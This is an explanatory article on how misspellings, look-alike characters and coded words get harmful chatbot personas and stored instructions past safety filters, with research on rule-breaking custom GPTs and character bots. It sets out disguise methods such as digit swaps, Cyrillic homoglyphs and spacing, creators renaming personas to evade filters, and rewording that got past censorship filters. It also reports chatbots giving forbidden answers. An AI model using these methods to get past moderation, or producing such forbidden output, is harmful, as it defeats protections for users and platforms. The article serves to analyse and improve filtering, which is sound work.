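# Misspellings, look-alike characters and coded words against safety filters on chatbot personas and stored instructions

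## What are persistent configuration fields, and how is their text checked?

A persistent configuration field holds text that someone enters once and an AI product then gives to a language model in every later conversation. On a character chatbot site, it is the form that describes the character. In a general assistant, it may be a box for standing preferences, and in a programming tool, a file of house rules. The text keeps influencing the model's replies until someone changes or deletes it.

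Companies forbid some uses of these fields and rely heavily on software to find entries that break the rules. The software ranges from lists of forbidden words to language models that check an entry against a written policy. A writer can disguise a forbidden entry by misspelling the word that would give it away, by swapping in a homoglyph (a character that looks like another but has a different computer code), or by using an innocent-sounding word that insiders understand. Few researchers have directly tested which checks on stored personas still work against these disguises. Much of the evidence comes from spam filtering, the moderation of abusive comments, and tests of filters on ordinary chat messages, so applying it to configuration text is an inference.

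### From a form to a prompt

Suppose someone wants to build Rosa, a retired casino dealer who teaches probability with a pack of cards. They could fill in a form on Character.AI, a platform where users create and share chatbot characters. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the entries of about 5.76 million characters from the site and listed the form's text fields. The fields appear below with what Rosa's creator might type.

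| Field | Limit in characters | Rosa's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | Rosa |
| Tagline | 50 | Thirty years behind the card table |
| Description | 500 | A retired casino dealer who teaches probability with a pack of cards. |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | Sit down. Want to know why the house always wins? |
| Definition | 32,000 | Rosa answers briefly, works her examples through with real numbers and advises people not to bet. |

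Saving the form stores these texts in a database. When a visitor opens a chat, the platform's software fetches them and inserts them into a system prompt, the set of instructions a model receives before the user's messages. Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character* includes a short example of a system message, which identifies the model as AcmeBot, an assistant for a technology company, and lists its duties. The user's question follows as a separate message. Rosa's prompt would look much the same, with her description in place of AcmeBot's duties.

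A language model does not by itself remember one reply when it writes the next, so at each turn the software sends it the instructions again, including Rosa's text, along with the conversation so far. Groeneveld, in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of a post on prompt design at Character.AI, lists the character, pinned memories, the user's own persona and the full conversation history among the parts of a prompt, and says that the company builds billions of prompts a day. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, uses a simpler prompt, which gives the model playing the character a character card, the dialogue so far and a cue to respond.

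Outsiders cannot see Character.AI's assembled prompt, so Kieserman and colleagues ran tests to find out whether each box reaches the model. They made 40 copies of a 21-year-old character and stated the age in only one box per copy, using the tagline, description, greeting and definition for ten copies each. When asked how old they were, 39 copies gave the right age and one refused to answer. In 50 further copies, the researchers put contradictory ages in different boxes. Some boxes seemed to take priority over others, though not consistently, and the more ages the researchers supplied, the more likely the chatbot was to give one that appeared nowhere in the form.

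The model used the tagline too, although its purpose is to help visitors find the character and an engineer could easily treat it as display text that needs only a glance. A check on personas therefore has to cover every field on the form, including the fifty-character tagline.

### Other fields of the same kind

Rosa's form is a persona field, a persistent configuration field that describes the character a chatbot is to play. A definition of 32,000 characters is several thousand words long, but not every platform has given creators so much room. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) describes a companion platform where creators selected keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", which conditioned the character's replies. If a platform offers only a fixed menu of such words, creators can't misspell them.

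Custom instructions do the same job for a user's own preferences. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) introduced them with the example of a teacher who no longer has to mention teaching third-grade science in every conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the box now holds 1,500 characters on the two cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others, and changes apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones. Mistral AI's *Set custom instructions* describes a similar field and also recommends it to teams that want shared terminology and formatting. Most of these instructions affect only the person who wrote them, so a bad one does less damage than a bad character that thousands of strangers can open.

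Shared custom chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPTs, are closer to the persona case. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* separates the name, description and conversation starters, which visitors see, from the instructions, which apply to every conversation. A builder can also attach up to 20 reference files.

OpenAI is retiring GPTs, which matters when reading research on them. Free and paid personal ChatGPT accounts can no longer create or publish new ones, a restriction quoted in an August 18, 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces can still do so where their settings and permissions allow, but OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that creation ended on October 26, 2026 in affected Enterprise workspaces, except those under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. Existing GPTs still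 run. Their standard retirement date is December 11, 2026, and OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* gives February 28, 2027 for FedRAMP workspaces and those with an approved deferral. The transition covers all plans, but the detailed dates in OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* describe Enterprise and may not apply to personal GPTs. Google may also be retiring Gems, its counterpart to GPTs. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications staff, says that their retirement starts in March 2027.

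OpenAI is moving builders from GPTs to plugins, which are packages that can contain "skills". A skill is also a set of reusable instructions, and OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that some builders can migrate a GPT's published instructions straight into one. Anything a filter missed in those instructions could move with them.

Rules files for coding agents are the last main kind. A coding agent is a model that reads and edits a programmer's files, and its standing instructions are usually in a plain text file inside the project folder. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* shows that skills are also text files, named SKILL.md, for use in both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A rules file can come with somebody else's code, in which case its author never filled in a company's form, so no check on a form could have stopped the text.

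### Three levels of check

Suppose Rosa's platform forbids characters that encourage gambling. The simplest defense is a lexical filter, which checks text for listed words, patterns or combinations of words. If "casino" is on the list, the filter blocks Rosa, even though she tells people not to bet. It allows a character who urges visitors to put their wages on a horse, as long as the entry avoids the listed words. A basic filter compares character codes, the numbers computers use to store letters. The Latin "a" is number 97 and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter is number 1072, so without some extra step the filter treats them as unrelated. Lexical filters are fast and cheap to run, and anyone can see why they blocked something.

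A shallow semantic check is a small classifier or similarity score that estimates meaning but lacks the chatbot's ability to interpret text. Engineers typically train the classifier on examples of allowed and prohibited entries, and it returns a score, for example between 0 and 1. Most modern classifiers process text as tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole common words or fragments of rare ones. Rosa's entry might score 0.6 because it shares so much vocabulary with gambling advertisements. The platform blocks entries that score above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would block Rosa's entry, while raising it to 0.7 would let her entry through along with some real advertisements.

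At the top stands the large-model judge, a general language model that decides, on request, whether a text breaks a written policy. It can take in the clause about advising people not to bet and let Rosa through. It also costs more and takes longer. (A guard model, which its makers train specifically to label text as allowed or prohibited, falls somewhere between the small classifier and the judge, depending on its size.)

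Kieserman and colleagues used a large model on real persona text, though for research rather than enforcement. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a character's name, tagline, greeting, description and definition together and had it report details such as age, gender and the fictional world the character came from. Accuracy was 93% for non-empty labels and 98% for empty ones, but creators have little reason to hide these facts. Judging harm is harder. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) had 20 language models judge 2,123 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. These were finished conversations rather than stored personas. The models could be effective on explicit harm but were limited on implicit harm, even though the users weren't trying to get past a filter.

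Two measures of how well these checks perform are recall, the share of prohibited texts that a filter catches, and the false positive rate, the share of allowed texts that it wrongly flags. If 50 of 1,000 chatbot characters break the rules and a filter flags 40 of them, its recall is 80%. If it also flags 19 of the 950 allowed characters, its false positive rate is only 2%, but nearly a third of the 59 flagged characters are innocent. Kieserman and colleagues cite a figure of 18 million characters on Character.AI. If nearly all of them were harmless, a false positive rate of 1% would mean almost 180,000 wrongly blocked.

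Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, or leaves one of them unchanged. Recall alone is therefore a poor measure of a filter, since a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. Disguised text lowers recall without changing the false positive rate on ordinary text. Because no additional honest users are blocked, a platform that judges its filter by complaints won't notice the drop in recall.

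### When the check runs

A platform can check the text when the creator saves it, during each conversation, or after the model has written its reply.

Checking text when it is saved takes the least computation, because one check covers all the conversations that follow. Character.AI does some of this. Kieserman and colleagues verified that the platform uses a basic keyword filter to keep slurs, profanity and similar language out of the creation form. They also found a chatbot whose text described it as a pedophile, and it was still there several months after they reported it. They infer that the platform enforces its basic filters inconsistently. One example doesn't show how often this happens (the next section covers rates), but this creator had not disguised anything. The word may have been missing from the filter's list, the text may have been older than the filter, or the filter may not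 have run on that field, and better handling of misspellings would not have fixed any of these problems.

OpenAI also described a check on custom instructions when users save them. It said in its 2023 announcement that its Moderation API, a service that other software can call to screen text for harmful content, should help prevent users from saving instructions that violate its policies. It added that the model itself could refuse or ignore instructions that would lead to prohibited replies.

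OpenAI's stated check on GPTs restricts distribution more than use. *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that OpenAI uses automated tools, such as its moderation API, to identify potentially problematic GPTs and may prevent them from being distributed. The builder can then edit the configuration or appeal. Users can also report GPTs, and a trained team reviews reports alongside the automated systems. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* adds that the owner of a blocked GPT can keep it private and continue using it. Blocking is therefore a sensible way to protect strangers, but it may not take the configuration out of use.

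Plugins go through a more elaborate check when their makers submit them to the public directory. Scans of the skills must finish before submission, authors see the automated findings, and a review team then examines the plugin. Changing a skill later requires a new upload, which is also checked. Showing authors the findings helps honest ones fix false alarms, but, as with any filter whose findings are disclosed, it could also help dishonest ones learn which wording passes.

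During a conversation, the software can check the user's new message, the whole assembled prompt, or both. The choice matters for stored text because it usually sits in the system prompt, which some guardrails skip. Cost matters too, since a platform that handles billions of prompts a day will be reluctant to send each one to a large-model judge.

The remaining option is to check the output. OpenAI says that its tools for ChatGPT cover completions (the model's replies) as well as prompts and uploads. An output check does not depend on how the creator spelled anything, because it is applied to the chatbot's words. It also tests how the chatbot actually behaves, whereas a character's entry records how its creator wants it to behave, as Kieserman and colleagues point out. Whether a violent description always produces a violent chatbot is still unknown. A chatbot can also behave in ways that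 its description does not call for. During the team's experiment with ages, one of the researchers asked a test character how old it was, and the exchange quickly took on intimate undertones.

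## How often do prohibited chatbot configurations get through?

Nobody outside the platforms can calculate the share of prohibited configurations that gets through, because outsiders see only the ones that passed and don't know how many people submitted. Suppose a site holds a million published characters and 1,000 of them promote casinos against its rules. The filter's recall is 90% if it blocked another 9,000 such characters and zero if it blocked none, but a visitor sees the same 1,000 in both cases.

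Researchers have measured how many published chatbots break the rules, or how often chatbots give unsafe answers. Their results range from 0.3% to 98%, largely because they chose chatbots and counted failures in very different ways. Much of what they found was not disguised.

### Custom GPTs

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested chatbots from the GPT Store, OpenAI's public directory of GPTs, against three of the company's rules. OpenAI did not allow GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, and it told builders not to assist academic dishonesty or compromise other people's privacy. The researchers searched the store for 15 plainly spelled keywords, five for each rule, including "girlfriend", "homework" and "coding". They found 821 GPTs and could test 782 of them.

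For each GPT, the team used a language model to generate five direct questions from the title and description, each inviting a forbidden answer. Software sent the questions to the GPT, and a large language model graded the replies. A GPT was non-compliant if it gave at least one forbidden answer, and 459 of the 782 (58.7%) did. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for the cybersecurity group, which the team tested on privacy.

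The overall figure therefore depends on how many GPTs of each kind the search returned. A search for recipes and travel plans would presumably have given a much lower rate, and a search for "girlfriend" alone would have given one close to 100%. Counting a GPT as a failure after one bad answer also raises the rate. If every GPT gave a forbidden answer to 16% of questions, independently each time, about 58% of them would fail at least one of five questions. But short, direct questions miss GPTs that give forbidden answers only in long conversations or under cleverer questioning, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues treat their rate as a lower bound. It may well be a lower bound for the GPTs they sampled, but it is weak evidence about the store as a whole.

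Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTracker*, came much closer to covering the whole store. Every two weeks between March and October 2024, they searched it for the 10,000 most common English words, collecting 755,297 GPTs in total. Using a language model's scores and human review, they identified 2,051 as misused, or about 0.3%. Their list of forbidden purposes included fraud, malware, hate speech and pornography but had no category for romance or cheating at school, so the 0.3% is not directly comparable with the 58.7%. Only a GPT's builder can see its system prompt, so the team had to judge by names, descriptions and conversation starters, and could identify only GPTs whose public text showed signs of misuse.

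Those GPTs were in the store despite OpenAI's review process. Some builders tried to hide what they were doing. The tactics Shen and colleagues highlight are connecting a GPT to outside services, leaving its real purpose out of the description, and sending users through redirected links. Even perfect detection of misspelled words would stop none of these tactics.

Neither team's search method was well suited to finding altered spellings. A search for "homework" mostly finds GPTs that use that word. If a builder had disguised it in the title and description, the search would probably have missed the GPT, unless the store's search engine could match the disguised word to the original. Searching for 10,000 common words can find more GPTs, since one with an odd word in its name may have ordinary words around it, but someone still has to recognize what the odd word means.

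### How much of the failure comes from the configuration?

Rodriguez and colleagues also put their questions to GPT-4 and GPT-4o without any custom configuration. They could repeat 688 of the 782 sets. In the GPT-4 results below, "failing again" means giving at least one forbidden answer.

| | Plain GPT-4 failed | Plain GPT-4 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT failed | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT passed | 14 | 292 |

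The custom GPTs failed 55.5% of these sets and plain GPT-4 failed 52.6%, so deleting every builder's text would have lowered the failure rate by only about three percentage points. The results for GPT-4o were almost the same. One widely used GPT that offered to search and summarize documents wrote a complete university-level essay when asked. Its public description contained nothing for a filter to flag. The GPT inherited this behavior from the underlying model, which also wrote essays on request.

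The romantic GPTs are a partial exception. OpenAI's rule was about what a GPT is for, and a general model that plays along with one affectionate question is not a product dedicated to romance. Treating the two as the same failure probably understates the configuration's effect. Several romantic GPTs also took on explicit partner personas or linked to outside companies that advertised similar chatbots, which the plain models did not do. In these cases, checking the stored text could reveal violations.

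The number of forbidden chatbots in a store also depends on how quickly the platform removes them. Five days after Rodriguez and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI replied and pointed them to a public form for reporting each GPT separately. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs on September 11, 2024, and 1,316 of them were gone by September 25, although five builders later recreated GPTs that OpenAI had taken down.

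### Characters on 16 platforms

The largest set of measurements on character chatbots comes from *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, by Wei, Zhang and Tyson. On each of 16 popular platforms, they tested 200 characters, half from among the most popular and half drawn at random from the site's default listing. Their 5,000 questions came from SALAD-Bench, an existing collection of safety tests that covers 16 kinds of harm, from defamation to fraud. Each character answered 50 questions, so each platform was tested on the full set twice, for a total of 160,000 answers.

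A guard model rated 65.1% of the platforms' answers unsafe, with individual platforms ranging from about 39% to 80%. The researchers gave the same questions to ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models averaged 17.7%, and each stayed below 25%. Newer models have since surpassed all ten. The researchers did not count adult content as unsafe when a platform allowed the character to produce it.

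Dangerous personas explain only part of the 47-point gap between these platforms and the general-purpose models. To compare characters across sites, Wei and colleagues subtracted each platform's average rate of unsafe answers from the rates of its characters. Cruel characters were about 13 points above their platform's average, and villains and criminals more than 15, while humble or optimistic characters were about 10 points below. These differences were large enough for the team to train a classifier to pick out the less safe characters. But a humble character on an average platform would still give unsafe answers to about 55% of the questions, three times the rate of the general-purpose models.

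The cause must therefore be something common to whole platforms, most likely the model. Many character sites run their own models, usually existing ones they have trained further to stay in character and talk more freely. Wei and colleagues suggest that this training, or the way the platforms prompt their models, has weakened safety in areas that have little to do with role-play. For example, the typical platform gave unsafe answers to about 60% of questions that invite unfair stereotypes or false beliefs, while the general-purpose models almost never did.

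They did not test this explanation, which would have meant running the same personas on different models. Their comparison also can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of role-play, because the general-purpose models answered without a persona and subtracting the platform average removes any effect that all personas share. If playing any character makes a model less careful, personas contribute more than the 10 or 15 points that separate one from another. The wide spread between platforms suggests that a company's choices matter a great deal, though the characters also differ from site to site.

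The 65.1% figure is a share of answers, not the rate at which prohibited personas get past a filter. Most of the characters, as written, may have broken no rule, and some of the unsafe answers will have come from villains behaving as readers expect. Wei and colleagues say that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth. Even a perfect check on the persona field would probably have left most of these answers unchanged.

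### How much text is there to check?

Lee and Joseph (2026) collected about three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025 for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, taking no more than five from any one creator. They analyzed 2,135,118 greetings in English. They did not count violations, but their impression was that most of the site is fairly harmless fan fiction.

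In their data, only 33% of the characters had a long description and only 4% had a definition, the longest field on the form. For most personas, a filter can therefore check little more than a name, a tagline and a greeting. Checking such short text takes little compute, but there is less context for working out what an odd word means. About 17% of the characters were not in English, so an English word list would be of limited use on them.

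About 48,000 characters, or 1.6% of the sample, accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. A platform that can't afford to have a large-model judge check every entry could start with those. This approach has some support from Wei and colleagues, who found popular characters less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of their 16 platforms, although the difference was statistically significant on only eight. But a persona written for a small community that promotes self-harm may never become popular enough to be given priority.

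Famous names are particularly hard to filter. By a cautious estimate, a quarter of the greetings belong to a known fictional world or a real star's fandom, and characters based on real people had taken part in about 2.2 billion interactions. A platform that blocked every famous name would lose much of its ordinary business. It can realistically block only a few, such as those of notorious killers, and a creator who wants to use one of those names has an obvious reason to change a letter.

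### Direct evidence of disguise

The most direct evidence that creators do this is in *Character Flaws*, a March 2025 report by Graphika, a company that studies online communities. Graphika's analysts searched five character platforms for personas that sexualized minors, promoted eating disorders or self-harm, or represented violent extremism, and read the forums where creators exchange advice.

Most of the chatbots the analysts counted were openly labeled. They found more than 10,000 labeled directly as sexualized minors or as role-play involving them, nearly all on a single site for sharing character files. They reported a little over 100 for the other four platforms. Extremist personas were rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform. Clever spelling is unlikely to explain such large differences between sites. They more likely reflect what each site tolerates and how thoroughly it checks,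 although the analysts' choice of search terms will also have affected the counts.

Some creators did disguise their entries, and Graphika describes several methods, including altering the spelling of a persona's name. The only example it names is an alleged killer portrayed by close to a dozen chatbots. Their creators often changed the spelling and relied on the picture to show who was meant. This is harder for a text-only filter to catch than an ordinary misspelling, because visitors can recognize the face even when the creator moves further from the real spelling than would be possible in text alone.

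Other creators used everyday words that imply a character's age or a forbidden theme without stating it. These entries contain no misspellings to correct, and blocking the words would remove many innocent characters. In one case, a celebrity's correctly spelled name stood for a harmful topic. Some entries in this group avoided giving an age but still described the abuse in blunt terms that even a basic word list could contain.

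Creators also borrowed terms from comics and animation fandoms, though it is less clear that they did so to avoid detection. Fans use many of these terms as ordinary genre labels, and a creator might choose them so that the intended audience can find the character. A filter that doesn't include the terms will miss them either way.

Graphika inferred the motive in all of these cases from the entries and the forum discussions. It judged that the altered names were "almost certainly" meant to avoid filters, which on its confidence scale means a probability of 95% to 99%. It judged that indirect language was "likely" meant to do the same, a probability of 55% to 80%. It does not say how many personas used either method, or how many had been blocked by filters before its analysts looked.

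The analysts also talked to some of the personas aimed at people with eating disorders. One explained a piece of the community's slang without extra prompting. The underlying model may have learned the word in training, in which case a creator could use it without defining it and the chatbot would still understand. But Graphika also says that creators had added the community's terminology to such personas, so the explanation may have come from there, and one conversation isn't enough to tell. The analysts easily got similar harmful encouragement from general-purpose chatbots, so the models needed little help from a persona to produce it.

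### How many failures are due to spelling?

None of these studies isolates the share of failures caused by spelling. A platform could estimate it by collecting forbidden entries that had passed its filter, restoring the normal spelling and running the filter again. If 100 casino personas had slipped through and the filter blocked 15 of them after correction, spelling would account for 15% of the failures. For a fair sample, the platform would have to find the 100 personas without searching for plainly spelled words, perhaps by having people review a random selection of entries. To calculate recall, the share of forbidden entries the filter catches, it would also need to keep the entries it had blocked.

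## Why does a changed spelling defeat a word list?

A lexical filter searches for a particular sequence of numbers, and a changed spelling produces a different sequence. In Unicode, the character numbering that nearly all modern software uses, "casino" is 99, 97, 115, 105, 110, 111. To check Rosa's description, the software compares these numbers with those of the first six characters. If any number differs, it moves forward one character and compares again, until all six match or the text runs out.

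If the creator types the digit 1 instead of the "i", the fourth number becomes 49 rather than 105, and the comparison fails even though the other five numbers match. A reader can still recognize the word from the other letters, the shape of the digit and the surrounding talk of cards and dealers, but the filter compares only the numbers. Even a capital letter would break the match, since "C" is 67 and "c" is 99, so programmers usually have a filter convert everything to lower case first.

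W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, sets out string matching in five steps. The software converts both strings to character codes, expands any escape codes for characters, normalizes the text if the format requires it, applies any special rules, and checks whether the two sequences are identical. W3C recommends that new web formats leave out normalization, even of upper and lower case, because it takes computing time and can change what a text means. This advice is reasonable for element names in a web page, because the page's author wants them to match, but some people who write personas are trying to avoid a match.

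### Kinds of changed spelling

| Kind of change | Example | Effect on the character codes |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | casnio | The right numbers in the wrong order |
| Phonetic spelling | kaseeno | A new first number, and two numbers in place of 105 |
| Digit for letter | cas1no | 49 in place of 105 |
| Homoglyph | casino, with a Cyrillic "а" | 1072 in place of 97 |
| Inserted space or mark | c a s i n o | The right numbers with a 32 after each of the first five |

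Typing errors are common and mostly accidental. The textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) cites error rates from 1–2% when people carefully retype printed text to 10–15% in web searches. A misspelling alone is therefore weak evidence that a creator is hiding something.

A human moderator will notice a digit in the middle of a word but can't tell a homoglyph from the letter it resembles. Some inserted characters are invisible, and these also have legitimate uses. W3C points out that the Persian words for "alone" and "bodies" differ only by an invisible character that stops two letters from joining. Writers often don't know that such characters are in their text, so a word can fail to match the list even when nobody tried to evade it.

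### Counting the variants

Suppose each letter of "casino" has three plausible alternatives. The "i", for example, could be replaced by a digit, an accented letter or a look-alike from another alphabet. Each of the six positions then has four options, so the word can be written in 4 to the power 6, or 4,096, ways, including the ordinary spelling. If the writer can also put one of three marks, or nothing, in each of the five gaps between letters, the total is 1,024 times as large, a little over four million.

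Software can easily store a few million strings, but it doesn't have to, because a single pattern that allows four options at each position covers all 4,096 forms. The difficulty is in writing the pattern. Its author must think of every alternative for every letter of every listed word, because the creator of a persona can get past the filter with any one that is missing.

The creator is also constrained, because the intended reader still has to recognize the word. Most people would probably struggle if all six letters had changed. But personas also give readers a lot of context, including pictures like those of the alleged killer in Graphika's report.

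### Matching anything close

An obvious fix is to block near misses as well as exact matches. This is called fuzzy matching, and it counts any string within a chosen edit distance of a listed word as a match. Lecture slides from Waterloo NLP define edit distance as the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that change one string into another. By this measure, "cas1no" is one edit from "casino" and "kaseeno" is three. "Casnio" is two edits away, although some versions of the measure count a swap of neighboring letters as one.

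With a 26-letter alphabet, 332 strings are exactly one edit from "casino":

- 150 substitutions, because each of the six letters can become any of 25 others;
- 6 deletions, one for each letter;
- 176 insertions. There are seven places to insert one of 26 letters, which makes 182, but adding a second "a" before the existing one gives the same string as adding it after. The same is true of the other five letters, so six of the 182 are duplicates.

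*Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (Pi and Zhang, 2025) gives formulas for these counts. With an alphabet of q letters, one substitution can turn a word of n letters into n(q − 1) different strings, and one insertion can turn it into (n + 1)(q − 1) + 1, whichever letters the word contains. The filter doesn't need to store the 332 strings, since it can calculate the distance between each word in the text and each word on the list.

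The 332 strings one edit away from "casino" include "casing", "Casio" (the maker of watches and calculators) and "Cassino" (the Italian town where armies fought in 1944). A filter that allows one edit could therefore block messages about sausage casings, watches or the Second World War that don't mention gambling.

The problem is worse for short words. Only 179 spellings are one edit away from "bet", but they include "be", "but", "get", "let", "set", "yet" and "best". A filter that blocked all of these would block nearly every persona written in English. A platform can reserve fuzzy matching for long words, but then it catches short words only when they are spelled exactly as listed.

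Fuzzy matching also misses many disguised spellings. Of the 4,096 forms counted above, one is the ordinary spelling and 18 change a single letter, so a filter that tolerates one edit catches 19. A filter that tolerates two edits catches 154, and someone can evade it by changing three letters. These counts aren't estimates of recall, because people don't choose disguises at random and probably favor light ones that are easy to read.

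Each further edit the filter tolerates also makes it match many more innocent words. Pi and Zhang's formula gives 17,701 strings that can be made by inserting two letters into "casino", before counting substitutions or deletions. At two edits, the filter would match "basin", "cabin", "casting" and "chasing". The spaced version, "c a s i n o", is easy to read but five edits away. A tolerance of five edits would also match the word "a", because deleting the other five letters of "casino" leaves only that letter.

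Edit distance suits accidental errors much better. Jurafsky and Martin report that most misspellings involve a single letter, so a simple spelling corrector considers only words one edit away. There may still be several candidates. Their example, "acress", could be a slip for "actress", "across" or several other words. A corrector that uses only the frequency of words and of particular typing errors ranks "across" first by a narrow margin. The original sentence contained the phrase "versatile acress whose", and once the corrector takes the neighboring words into account, it ranks "actress" first by a wide margin.

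Two of their other findings complicate fuzzy matching on personas. Simple correctors tend to replace rare but correct words, such as names, with common ones, and fiction is full of invented names. Studies also suggest that between 25% and 40% of spelling errors produce another real word, as when someone types "minuets" for "minutes". These errors leave no strange string to detect, so a filter that tries to catch them has to treat ordinary words as suspicious.

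### Blocking Scunthorpe

A filter can also block harmless text, even without fuzzy matching. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. According to Tedium (2016), customer support told one resident that, for signing in, the town was now called Sconthope. An AOL spokeswoman confirmed that the company had renamed it to avoid offense and said that technicians were working to remove the block. Programmers have called this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem ever since.

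On Rosa's platform, a filter that searched for "bet" anywhere in the text would block "better", "alphabet", "diabetes" and "Tibet". The usual remedy is to match only complete words. The filter then allows those four words, but it also allows "betting" unless somebody lists it separately, and a writer can get "casino" through by joining it to the next word. The platform could instead keep searching inside words and maintain a list of exceptions, but it will learn about many of them only when people complain that harmless text was blocked.

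AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player types, had a related problem in 2021. After some players published stories that sexualized children, OpenAI, which supplied the model, changed its policy to prohibit such content. Latitude, the company behind the game, had very little time to comply, and it admits in *OpenAI and Filters* that it rushed out a simple filter and executed it poorly. False positives made it hard to write a story even for players who accepted the policy, and the software automatically banned some people who had done nothing wrong.

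Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning, according to a Wired report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player described a story in which the game blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told Vice that flags like this were errors. Players also posted screenshots of material that the filter should have caught but missed, despite its many false alarms.

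Unlike the string inside "Scunthorpe", "8-year-old" is a complete expression, so matching whole words would not have prevented the false alarm over the laptop. The filter needed to check what was eight years old. Techdirt describes the check as keyword searches, but Latitude referred at the time to an algorithm and a model, so simple word matching may not explain every false alarm. In August 2021 Latitude announced that it had agreed with OpenAI on a new approach that would produce fewer incorrect flags.

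### Word lists in current use

Companies still use word lists. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI runs a basic keyword filter on its character form. The most detailed recent evidence comes from chatbots in China, where the law requires companies to block certain political subjects.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five services (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for a February 2026 security conference. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they drew up 80 potentially sensitive questions and wrote each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked every service each version five times. They also intercepted the traffic between their browser and the services, which let them distinguish blocks by an outside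 filter from refusals written by the model.

The researchers found that the services still relied on what they call traditional, dated blocking strategies. They couldn't read the filters' code, so they inferred how the filters worked from what got blocked. When a service rejected a question before searching or answering, they sent its key terms on their own and in combination. Every such question contained at least one combination that triggered the filter by itself. The blocks were also very consistent. Qwen blocked 33 questions at this stage, counting each language version separately, and blocked every one in all five runs. The models' own refusals were much less consistent, occurring in only three of five runs on average.

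The differences between languages also suggest that the filters use word lists. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen's filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed territory in English, but the service usually answered both in Chinese. A check based on meaning should treat translations more alike. Separate word lists could easily differ in this way because someone has to compile each one.

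This is good evidence of keyword matching, but it isn't conclusive. A small classifier can also give the same text the same score every time, and one heavily weighted phrase may by itself push the score over the threshold. Whatever the mechanism, every question that the input filters had blocked got through once the researchers reworded it.

Ablove and colleagues tested chat messages, not stored fields. It is a fairly safe inference that their result also applies to personas checked by the same kind of filter, because string comparison works the same way on text from a chat box or a form. The services have also changed since March 2025, and some may have replaced their filters.

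Filters that look for combinations of words are a popular way to reduce false positives. Ablove and colleagues cite earlier research that found such rules on the messaging app WeChat. If Rosa's platform blocked only entries that contained both "casino" and "bonus", Rosa could keep her old job. But the rule would also be easier to evade, because a creator who wanted to advertise a casino would need to disguise only one of the two words and could choose the easier one.

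### What word lists still do well

Companies with capable language models of their own still use word lists, an old technique, partly because they are fast. Standard search algorithms can look for thousands of listed words in one pass through a text, so checking even a 32,000-character definition takes a tiny fraction of a second. A chatbot company can check every message without keeping the user waiting, and every persona edit at almost no cost.

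Word lists are also predictable, because the same text always gets the same result. When that result is wrong, an employee can find and remove the entry responsible within minutes. Adding a new forbidden term is just as quick, whereas a classifier may need new examples and retraining. A company that has to show a regulator that it blocks a particular phrase can't rely on a model that refuses only three times out of five. Fuzzy matching is less predictable, because few people would expect a rule against "casino" to also block "casing" in a text about sausages.

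Many people who break the rules don't try to hide it, so a plain word list would probably have caught a large share of the openly labeled personas that Graphika counted.

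## Why can a chatbot understand text that its filter misses?

When a creator types "cas1no" into a persona field, a filter has to approve or reject the text quickly and with little computation. The chatbot then processes the same text with a much larger model and follows it. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats this imbalance as standard in current systems, where filters make fast decisions based on shallow analysis while the model can reason at length before it answers.

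A word list misses "cas1no" because one character code has changed. A changed spelling can also affect small classifiers and similarity scores, even though they don't depend on exact spellings, because it disrupts an earlier step in which software divides the text into tokens.

### How a misspelling breaks up a word

A tokenizer, the software that produces these tokens, picks them from a fixed vocabulary in which each has an ID number. During training, the model learns a list of values for each ID that reflects how writers use that token. "Casino" is common enough that it may have its own token. "Cas1no" almost certainly doesn't, so the tokenizer might split it into "cas", "1" and "no", none of which has much to do with gambling.

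In another example, from *LiteToken* (2026), typing "assembly" with a third "s" can make a tokenizer split it into the rude word "ass" and "sembly", a fragment so rare that a model may have learned little about it. According to *TokSuite* (2025), such errors tend to cause more problems for tokenizers that keep whole words together, because one wrong character breaks up a familiar word.

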